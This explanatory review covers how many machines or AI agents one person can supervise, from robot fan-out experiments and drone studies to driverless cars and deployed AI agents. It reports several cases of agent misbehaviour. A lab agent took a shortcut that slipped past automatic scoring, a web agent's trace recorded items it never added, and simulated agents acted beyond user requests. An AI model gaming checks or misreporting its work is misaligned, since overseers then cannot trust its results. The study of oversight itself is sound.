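The formula assumes that the person reaches every robot as soon as it needs help. If each robot waits 60 seconds, adding that wait to the interaction time in the denominator lowers the fan-out to 240 / (60 + 60) + 1 = 3.

The shop could apply the formula to its refund agent. If the agent hands over a case every four minutes on average and the clerk takes a minute to settle it, one clerk could supervise five copies. The calculation doesn't use the number of actions the agent can take.

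A high fan-out isn't always an advantage. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time without making it better. If the refund agent, which handles eight complaints between handovers, is slowed to half speed, its neglect time doubles and its fan-out rises from five to nine, but the clerk still spends one minute on every eight complaints. The shop should therefore compare agents that work at different speeds by the clerk's time per complaint.

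Neglect time and interaction time can also rise together. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic. It might run alone for much longer, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that the person has less free time.

### Robots in a maze

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) tested the idea on simulated robots that searched mazes for targets. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without a user, by putting a robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing how long it made progress. This consistently overestimated how long users left robots alone. Videotapes showed that users redirected robots early when they saw dead ends coming. Users also set short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots to get around obstacles. A robot's ability therefore set only an upper limit on how long people neglected it.

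Olsen and Wood replaced neglect time with activity time, which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. It includes any work the robot does while the user is attending to it, so the formula becomes activity time divided by interaction time, without the plus one. If the robot in the earlier example works throughout the 60-second interaction, its activity time is 300 seconds and the fan-out is still five.

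To measure fan-out directly, they gave each player 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and recorded the average number that were active. Their first paid volunteers often made little effort, so they held races with cash prizes for groups of eight. There were three types of robot. The simple type stopped at any obstacle, the bouncing type could get past small ones, and the planning type worked out a route around the obstacles it could see. These are the average fan-outs:

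| Robot | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, low-resolution display |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

These results are strong evidence against using degrees of freedom to predict how much supervision a machine needs. All three types moved in the same two dimensions and had the same controls, yet players kept three and a half times as many planning robots active as simple ones. Removing some obstacles raised the planning robots' fan-out by 78 percent, and a display that forced players to scroll reduced it by 22 percent.

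The races are weaker evidence for the formula itself. Interaction time is largely thinking, which nobody can observe, so Olsen and Wood calculated it by dividing activity time by fan-out. If interaction time depends on the controls, it should be the same for all three types of robot, and in the first two races the differences were too small to be statistically significant. But the average number of active robots is the rate at which a player issues commands multiplied by how long each command keeps a robot active, so dividing activity time by fan-out gives roughly the average time between commands. The races therefore show that players issued commands at a fairly steady pace whichever robots they had. Because activity time and fan-out were measured in the same races, the results don't show that anyone could have predicted the fan-out.

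In another race, Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots run five times as fast, and their fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62. Multiplying fan-out by speed suggests that a player's robots together covered about 80 percent more ground. A company that switches to a faster AI agent might likewise find that each clerk can supervise fewer copies but gets more work done.

### Predicting a team's performance from one robot

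Crandall and colleagues measured neglect time by having participants guide a robot for a while, then solve arithmetic problems or guide a second robot for a set period before returning to the first. This showed how far the first robot's performance had dropped and how long it took to recover. In a simulation with 40 students, a robot following a list of waypoints still performed at about 40 percent of its capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, while robots that needed a joystick or an instruction at each junction had almost stopped making progress.

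Crandall and colleagues then used the method to predict how long one person would take to collect nine targets with a team of three robots. They based the predictions on measurements of 13 people, who each guided robots in two ways, junction by junction and by marking a region for the robot to explore. The predictions covered all four possible mixes of the two control methods, in mazes of three levels of complexity. Another 24 people then supervised the teams.

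The predictions were close in the simplest mazes, and they put the teams in nearly the right order at every level of maze complexity. But in complex mazes, teams with two or three junction-by-junction robots finished much sooner than predicted. The formula assumes that the robots work independently, but here any robot could collect any target. Overloaded participants spread their robots around the maze, waited for a target to appear near one of them, and ignored the rest.

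Interaction between machines can also lower the fan-out. When Olsen and Wood started all their robots in one corner, players couldn't get many of them moving because the space was too crowded. Two copies of the refund agent might pay the same customer twice, leaving the clerk with a problem that wouldn't show up in a test of one copy.

This experiment comes closest of the robot experiments to a fair test of a predictor, because Crandall and colleagues took their measurements in advance, from different people, and compared several kinds of team. But they predicted how fast three robots would finish, not how many robots a person could handle, and they had only 9 to 15 runs for each combination of team and maze.

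### Trouble that nobody has noticed

The version of the formula with waiting time comes from Cummings and Mitchell's *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). They asked 12 people to supervise four simulated drones on a military mission. The drones flew themselves, but the operator had to change the drones' plans when something unexpected happened. Each person completed one session with seven such events and another with 13. Three people worked at each of four levels of computer assistance.

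Cummings and Mitchell distinguished three sources of delay. Drones waited an average of 82 seconds while the operator worked on their problem, 35 seconds while the operator dealt with another drone, and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't realised that anything was wrong. Cummings and Mitchell call this failure to notice a loss of situation awareness, and they recorded it when a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing. It accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones.

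In the harder sessions, including these delays cut the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the type of assistance. The drop was 36 percent even with the most automated version, which automatically armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version warned of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked other problems, and Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these users weren't effectively controlling even the four drones they had.

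The 67 percent figure is a difference between two formulas' predictions. Every participant had four drones, so the experiment didn't test whether people could manage the number either formula predicted. With three people in each group, individual differences could also have affected the comparison between types of assistance. The finding that unnoticed trouble caused more delay than queues did is more convincing, because it held at both workloads.

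Unnoticed trouble could be even more common with the refund agent. A robot stuck in a maze stops moving, but an agent that starts accepting false complaints keeps paying refunds at its usual speed, so its activity time would look excellent. To find its real neglect time, the shop would have to check a sample of its decisions and work out how soon the error rate passed the acceptable limit.

The formula also can't show that a machine is impossible to supervise, because the plus one keeps fan-out from falling below one, however long the delays. Olsen and Wood's fastest simple robots had a measured fan-out of 0.89, meaning players couldn't keep even one moving all the time.

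Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that older formulas are too optimistic because neglect time combines what the robot can do alone with how people choose to divide their attention. Perkins measures the two separately. The robot's capability determines its potential fan-out, which is an upper limit, and the actual fan-out depends on how well the person's attention matches that capability. In three experiments, this model predicted measured fan-out significantly better than the older formulas did.

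The shop could therefore estimate an upper limit by testing its refund agent alone, but it would have to watch its clerks at work to find the actual fan-out. Perkins also found that a person can supervise more machines by giving commands to whole groups of them, but then sees and directs each one less well. A clerk who changes the refund policy for 50 agents at once may not notice that one of them has misunderstood it.

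### When several machines need help at once

Even if the clerk notices every problem immediately, some agents will have to wait. The basic formula works if requests arrive at regular intervals, so that the clerk finishes with one agent just as the next needs help. Suppose instead that the 240 seconds of neglect time and 60 seconds of interaction time are averages, and that both vary at random. A standard queueing model (with exponentially distributed times) then gives these results for one clerk:

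| Copies of the agent | Share of time the clerk is busy | Average wait for the clerk | Fan-out with that wait included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 55% | 28 seconds | 3.7 |
| 4 | 69% | 48 seconds | 3.2 |
| 5 | 80% | 75 seconds | 2.8 |

With five copies of the agent, the clerk is free a fifth of the time, yet each copy still waits more than a minute on average because several often need help at once. Three copies is the largest team that doesn't exceed its own calculated fan-out. The wait grows with the size of the team, so the shop can't measure it with two copies and use the result to plan for six. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which people performed much worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time, a level the clerk nearly reaches with four copies.

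This calculation assumes that the agents need help at unrelated times. If a courier loses a van full of parcels, every copy of the agent may start passing unusual complaints to the supervisor in the same hour. The average neglect time over a month would be of little use in predicting that.

If the supervisor is like a server in a queue, software might improve results by choosing which machine gets help next. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, with 30 people who each supervised eight simulated robots searching for disaster victims. The robots developed faults that took different amounts of time to fix, and in theory, fixing the quickest ones first gets the most repairs done. But participants found no more victims when the software showed them only the fault that was quickest to fix than when they saw every fault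 and chose for themselves.

Lewis and colleagues suggest that people may switch tasks less efficiently when they don't control the timing. But participants missed more of the victims that appeared on their screens when they chose freely, an average of 15, compared with 13 when the software showed only the quickest repair. A supervisor who also has other work, such as looking for victims, is only partly like a server in a queue.

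*Teams*, part of an online review of research on human–robot interaction, describes fan-out as only a guideline for designers. It also discusses the alternative question of how many people a fixed number of robots needs if those people can hand robots over to one another. Companies that run driverless cars face this problem.

### Remote assistants for driverless cars

Driverless cars sometimes ask a person in an office for advice, for example about an unusual road closure. Waymo (2026) disclosed in February that it had about 70 people on duty as remote assistance agents at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for every 43 cars, so each car could receive at most 84 seconds of an agent's time per hour on average. The cars drove more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent worked.

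The ratio isn't a fan-out in the sense of the robot experiments. Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in a letter that its agents don't monitor particular cars (Aurora, Waymo and other companies, 2026). A car sends a request, and an available agent with the right training answers it, usually within seconds, then returns to a shared pool. The car remains in control and can reject the advice. It resolves most requests by itself before anyone answers.

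Sharing agents greatly reduces waiting. Suppose requests arrive at random, take ten seconds on average, and keep agents busy 80 percent of the time. In a standard queueing model, a car that could call only one agent would wait 40 seconds on average. If any of 70 agents could answer, the average wait would be less than a tenth of a second. A company with 70 clerks could similarly shorten waits by letting any of them help any refund agent.

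The number of cars per agent also depends on how a company counts. Four million miles a week averages only eight miles per hour for each of the 3,000 cars, day and night, so many of them were probably parked or charging at any given time. In its letter, Waymo describes the remote agents as a small part of the staff who support the fleet, and counting the others would lower the number of cars per person.

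More importantly, the ratio measures the oversight Waymo supplies, which may be more or less than its cars need. The agents could be idle most of the time or constantly busy. Knowing how often the cars request help would help to settle this, but *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies Markey questioned refused to disclose their request rates. The ratio also doesn't show how often agents make errors like one the report describes, in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information.

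Regulation can also determine the ratio. According to the website Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required one remote operator for every three cars, partly because of concern about taxi drivers' jobs, and have since relaxed the rule. Under the original rule, a company would have had 14 times as many operators per car as Waymo, even if its cars were equally reliable.

Despite these problems, the figures help in judging degrees of freedom as a measure. A car on a flat road has three degrees of freedom, like the coin on a table, and its driver has only a few controls. An ordinary car needs a driver's attention for the whole journey, whereas a Waymo car gets at most 84 seconds an hour from a remote agent. Both cars have the same degrees of freedom, but software manages them in the Waymo car, as it does in the drone that holds its own position.

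The remaining requests come largely from the car's surroundings, which can vary in far more ways than its controls can. Motional, another of the companies, wrote that about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. After its cars got better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles, that share fell to about 6 percent. Motional gave only shares, so the total number of requests could have risen or fallen, but the kinds of problems its cars needed help with changed even though their basic controls did not.

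The comparison involves only one kind of machine, so it doesn't rule out an effect from adding degrees of freedom. Giving that machine new abilities might well create new reasons to ask for help. Testing this would require comparing machines that differ in what they can do but are equally reliable and work in similar surroundings. The request rates that the companies withheld would be a good place to start.

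### AI agents that share one person's attention

People who run several AI agents at once have a similar problem. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a group of agents that each lack one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search its records for the answer, do other work, or send a question to the person they share. That person is available only some of the time and answers one question per period.

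Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score calculated for each agent separately can always put the questions in the best order. In their example, agent A has the most urgent task and a 75 percent chance of finding its answer in the records. Agent B's task is less urgent, but B has only a 10 percent chance of finding its answer there. If these are the only two agents, the person should answer A first. Adding agent C, whose task is the least urgent and which can get its answer only from the person, reverses this order even though nothing about A or B has changed. The person should then answer B first, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the person free to answer C.

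The delay a question causes depends on who else is waiting for an answer. Suppose two agents can do nothing until they get an answer, and the person is available half the time. Answering one delays the other by two periods on average. Wang and colleagues calculate such delays for each pair of agents and use them to decide which agents should search, which should ask, and whose question the person should answer.

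In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method cost on average only 0.07 percent more than the best possible policy and 18 to 31 percent less than three simple rules, such as always asking. It also cost less than a version that ignored competition between agents. That saving grew from 2.3 percent with four tasks to 12.1 percent with 48, which suggests that measuring agents one at a time becomes more misleading as a team grows.

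Wang and colleagues then tried the method on purchasing tasks, using language-model agents and a scripted program in place of the person. When the program was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the method cost 11.2 percent less than the version that ignored competition. This figure is an average over only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely. When the program was always available and searching was equally expensive, the two versions cost the same.

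The results also give a reason not to judge agents by how often they ask questions. An agent with other work to do can sometimes save time by asking early and working while it waits. In one example, the probability that the person has to answer rises from 50 to 75 percent when the agent is given an extra unit of work, though the agent acts optimally in both cases. A refund agent that asked about a missing photograph while it checked the delivery records might interrupt the clerk more often but settle complaints sooner.

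The model covers only agents that know what information they lack, never act on a guess, and always receive correct answers. It therefore leaves out unnoticed problems, which caused the most delay in the drone experiment.

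## Evidence from deployed AI agents

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether an agent's freedom predicts how much oversight it needs. Such a test would count the tools or permissions of many agents before launch, or rate their autonomy, and then measure how much review each one needed. The closest work estimates how much review different agents need, but it doesn't vary what the agents can do.

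### How many cases a person would have to review

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital patients, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system searched the patient's records, gave one of four verdicts, and stated how confident it was. A hospital could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to a clinician. If it accepts a share c of the verdicts, a share a of those are right, and the clinician gets a share h of the remaining cases right, then

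reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 0.9. For each system, they used half of the cases to find the confidence threshold that required the least review, then tried that threshold on the other half. A system passed if they could be 95 percent confident that its reliability was at least 76 percent. These are some of the results:

| System | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to a clinician |
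| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 65.9% | 67.7% |

All 16 systems searched the records with the same tools, so they would all have the same tool count. Yet among the 14 that passed without sending every case to the clinician, the share of cases sent for review ranged from 21 to 68 percent. Of the other two, one failed and one passed only by sending every case.

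Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its mistakes. About 84 percent of Sonnet 5's accepted verdicts were right, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4. A refund agent that was good at marking its doubtful cases would save the clerk a lot of reading.

Chatrath and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone doesn't determine how much oversight a system needs. Accuracy is still a good guide, because across the 14 systems it has a correlation of −0.81 with the share of cases sent for review. Part of this correlation follows from the formula, since a less accurate system has to send more cases to a clinician who is right 90 percent of the time.

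The quality of the confidence ratings had almost no correlation with the amount of review (0.14). Some systems used only a few confidence levels, which left few possible thresholds. Qwen's ratings were the best at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, but its nearest workable threshold gave 87 percent reliability, 11 points more than necessary, and so required extra review.

These figures are calculated, because no clinician reviewed the cases. They measure the number of cases, not the time needed to review them, and some cases may take far longer than others. A shop could use the same method to test how an agent's freedom affects the oversight it needs. The shop could run its refund agent on old complaints with four tools and again with five, and compare how many cases had to go to the clerk to keep wrong refunds within the shop's limit.

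### What Anthropic's usage data measure

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise agents in real use. It draws on 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, and on about half a million Claude Code sessions. Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the records for privacy reasons, so a Claude model rated how complex each task was and labeled whether a person was involved. When the researchers checked its labels by hand on other data, the "nobody involved" labels were nearly always correct, but the model sometimes labeled a person as involved when nobody was.

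According to these labels, people were involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits because the model tended to label tool calls as involving people when they didn't.

The two percentages show how much oversight people supplied. If they measured how much oversight the tasks needed, they would imply that writing a compiler needs less supervision than editing a line of code. Anthropic suggests that people may oversee complex tasks less because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and because these tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. On complex tasks in Claude Code, people interrupted the agent more often, and the agent stopped to ask questions more than twice as often, than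 on the simplest tasks. Both results suggest that complex tasks needed more attention.

The share of tool calls that a person approves can also be a poor measure of the total work of oversight. Suppose a person approves the only edit in a simple task and 67 of the 100 tool calls in a complex one. The share is lower for the complex task, but the person has to make 67 times as many approvals.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose with experience, from 5 to about 9 percent. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Experienced users therefore appear to supervise less if we count approvals, but nearly twice as much if we count interruptions.

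Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the experienced users may also have had harder tasks. Not every interruption is a correction, either. In 32 percent of interruptions, people provided missing context or corrections, and in 17 percent they stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some wanted to do the next step themselves.

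The most useful figures for estimating demand come from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Claude Code could edit files and run commands throughout, so there is no sign that its action space shrank. The agent probably needed less help, perhaps partly because staff had learned to give it better instructions. If staff had only become less attentive, the success rate would probably not have doubled.

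This evidence is only suggestive. The success rate covers the hardest tasks, whereas the number of interventions is an average over all sessions, so the two figures may describe different work. Also, a Claude model judged which tasks succeeded.

Claude Code's longest turns show that an agent's autonomy doesn't depend only on the model. The 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It rose steadily instead of jumping when new models came out, then fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent has, so tests before deployment can't fully predict it.

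Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* also studies Claude Code's longest turns and defines a turn as the activity between two human inputs. Turn length defined this way goes up whenever people step in less often, so using it to predict how often they step in would be circular.

### What people miss when they check an agent's work

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74 percent of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Usage records can't show how well people judge agents' work, because nobody knows how many errors they missed. Researchers can measure this in experiments, where they know the right answers.

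In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants supervised Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and shows a trace (a record of its steps) with summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, each person gave the agent three tasks at once. Among the attempts that finished, the agent failed in 1 of 9 to put a pizza in an online basket, 5 of 10 to list tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 to compare ticket prices at an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three then got the right answer. In the failed pizza attempt, the participant believed the trace, which recorded three items added to the basket, but the basket held only two.

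The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognised wrong answers 39 percent of the time. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they did so 65 percent of the time but took about nine minutes instead of seven. The tasks differed between designs, which may explain some of the gap. Several participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

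The final study added the list of requirements and assumptions to the trace and linked each item to the evidence for it. Each participant judged four answers with the standard trace and four with the new interface, and half of the answers were wrong. The reported averages imply these results:

| | Standard trace | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
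| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught the same number of wrong answers with both interfaces, but with the new one they were more confident about the ones they missed. With so few participants, the differences in review time could be due to chance. Still, a company that measured only review time and confidence would have thought the new interface made the agent easier to oversee.

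The participants were right about 75 percent of the time, well below the 90 percent that Chatrath and colleagues assumed for clinicians. If the clinicians were right only 75 percent of the time, the threshold for Claude Sonnet 5 would still pass their test, but the one for GPT-5.4 would not.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a programming agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious defect that failed an automatic check, and in two it had a silent defect that passed the check. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

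The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

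In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required check of the code, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to look again. In 35 cases, they ran a test that could reveal the defect, and in five of those they saw the evidence but didn't recognise what it meant.

In one task, which was similar to the refund agent's work, the code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal this mistake, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should return to zero. Giving the clerk who approves such code more time helps only if the clerk thinks of the right test.

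### Errors in a biology laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes errors that, unlike the deliberate defects in that experiment, arose naturally in a computational biology laboratory. Scientists there were testing how well agents such as Claude Code did ordinary research tasks. The report, written for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork with the team.

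One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those values across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the result was within the permitted margin and passed the automatic scoring. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

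The refund agent could make a similar mistake by refunding $40 on a $40 order because the previous customer got $40. A clerk who checked only the amount would approve the refund, and the next customer might get the wrong amount.

Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. The lead researcher could check such work quickly by plotting the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. A serious mistake could be obvious at a glance, but the plot would still look right if every label were shifted by one video frame. An agent could introduce that error when moving data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one.

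These cases show that the same agent can make errors that take seconds to spot and others that require someone to reconstruct its work. The cases come from one laboratory, and Passi and Singh don't report how often such errors occurred or how long the reviews took.

### Evidence on approval fatigue

People may also check less carefully because they have to do it so often. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns of this approval fatigue and adds that relying on automation erodes the skills people need to notice mistakes. It is a position paper, and much of its support comes from research on older kinds of automation and from users' own accounts.

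In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide what to let agents do. Participants were more comfortable granting limited, low-risk access than access to sensitive data or permission for destructive actions. How closely they supervised agents depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference, so software shouldn't treat them as permission for future actions. Because the study relies on what people say they do, it can't measure how many bad requests they approve.

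In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no professional software background each supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or blocked every action, and another left the decisions to an AI model. A third group first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rule could be to allow it, forbid it, or ask each time.

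The rules reduced the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but total time didn't reliably fall once Yan included the time spent setting the rules. The share of unwanted actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in the group with rules than in the group that decided on each action separately. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133.

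This counts against a simple version of approval fatigue. If too many requests were the main reason for careless approvals, people with fewer requests should have blocked more of the unwanted actions. But the groups differed in several ways, and having set rules may have made people feel safer. The day was also short. In a later Anthropic report on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, average use was 20 hours a week, far longer than a laboratory session. A direct test would compare how many bad requests the same person catches early on and after hundreds of approvals.

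Yan's results are also a reason for caution about Anthropic's internal figures. Approval requests fell by 39 percent in the experiment, as did interventions among Anthropic's staff. But the agent in the experiment behaved the same way in every group, so its need for oversight hadn't changed.

### Other predictors of oversight

Reliability is the alternative to counting degrees of freedom with the best support from measurements. Chatrath and colleagues found in their calculations that accuracy was closely related to the share of cases for review. In Baheri and Wei's simulation, the largest of three models with identical permissions needed by far the fewest automatic interventions. In both studies, systems with the same tools needed different amounts of oversight, though neither study measured how much time a person spent on it.

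Passi and Singh argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent. Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence for this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is far from conclusive.

A more reliable agent can leave fewer errors even if complacency is common. Suppose one refund agent makes 100 wrong refunds in 1,000 and an alert clerk catches 60 of them, leaving 40. A better agent makes 20 in 1,000 and a bored clerk catches only two, leaving 18. The shop is better off with the second agent, although it is paying for a review that catches almost nothing. If it can tolerate only ten wrong refunds, it still needs a review that catches half of the 20.

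There is also evidence that ease of checking matters. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants using the same agent and interface fixed only 8 percent of the silent defects in one task but 75 percent in another. This difference hadn't appeared in the pilot study. If people who design defects can't tell which ones others will miss, a manager may also struggle to estimate ease of checking before launch. Planting errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewers find may be the most practical way to measure it.

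The comparison between fields is less certain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* contrasts software, where programs can check results and errors surface quickly, with law, where a qualified person has to assess the work. Anthropic likewise suggests that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance. Both claims are arguments, with no measurements of how long reviewing takes in different professions. *Looks Fine to Me* also shows that people miss many errors even in software.

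*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* helps explain why. The developers in that study often treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time, but they catch only errors that the plan or the tests would reveal.

The case for reversibility rests mostly on argument. If a supervisor can undo an action, checking it afterwards may be enough. The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study considered an action's consequences when deciding how closely to look. Anthropic's model labelled only 0.8 percent of tool calls as irreversible. At that rate, a company could have a person approve every irreversible action and review only eight calls in 1,000.

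In a typical case, the refund agent might look up an order, pay a refund and email the customer. Anthropic counts emailing a customer as irreversible. Two of the agent's three actions would then need approval, a much larger share than Anthropic's average. That average is low partly because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version of a file. Reversibility also helps only if somebody notices the problem. A scientist could easily correct labels that were one frame out, but might publish the results before noticing the error.

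The evidence on how speed affects oversight of AI agents is again mainly argument. Passi and Singh point out that a person watching an agent live has to interpret its actions while it is already taking the next ones. Olsen and Wood tested the effect of speed with robots and found that people could keep fewer of them active when they moved faster. But slow agents cause problems too. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study found Magentic-UI so slow that they wanted to do other work while it ran, and they then found it hard to resume where they had left off. How much speed matters probably depends on when actions take effect. If the shop holds every payment until the next day, it makes little difference to the clerk whether the agent took two seconds or two minutes to propose it.

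The claim that interaction among AI agents makes them harder to oversee also rests mostly on argument. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that agents from different organisations can together cause failures that no single organisation's controls can prevent. Passi and Singh point out that even within one team, an agent may fail to ask for information it needs or may pass incomplete information to another.

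If the shop used one agent to judge complaints and another to pay refunds, the first might approve a complaint without telling the second that the customer had already received a partial refund. Requiring the first agent to share this information could prevent an overpayment without changing either agent's permissions, so a count of their tools wouldn't reflect the improvement.

A team of agents can also leave its supervisor a lot to read. Passi and Singh give an example from a study of Magentic-One, which has five agents. When asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart, the agents exchanged 90 messages before they answered. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take a supervisor about half an hour to read at an ordinary speed.
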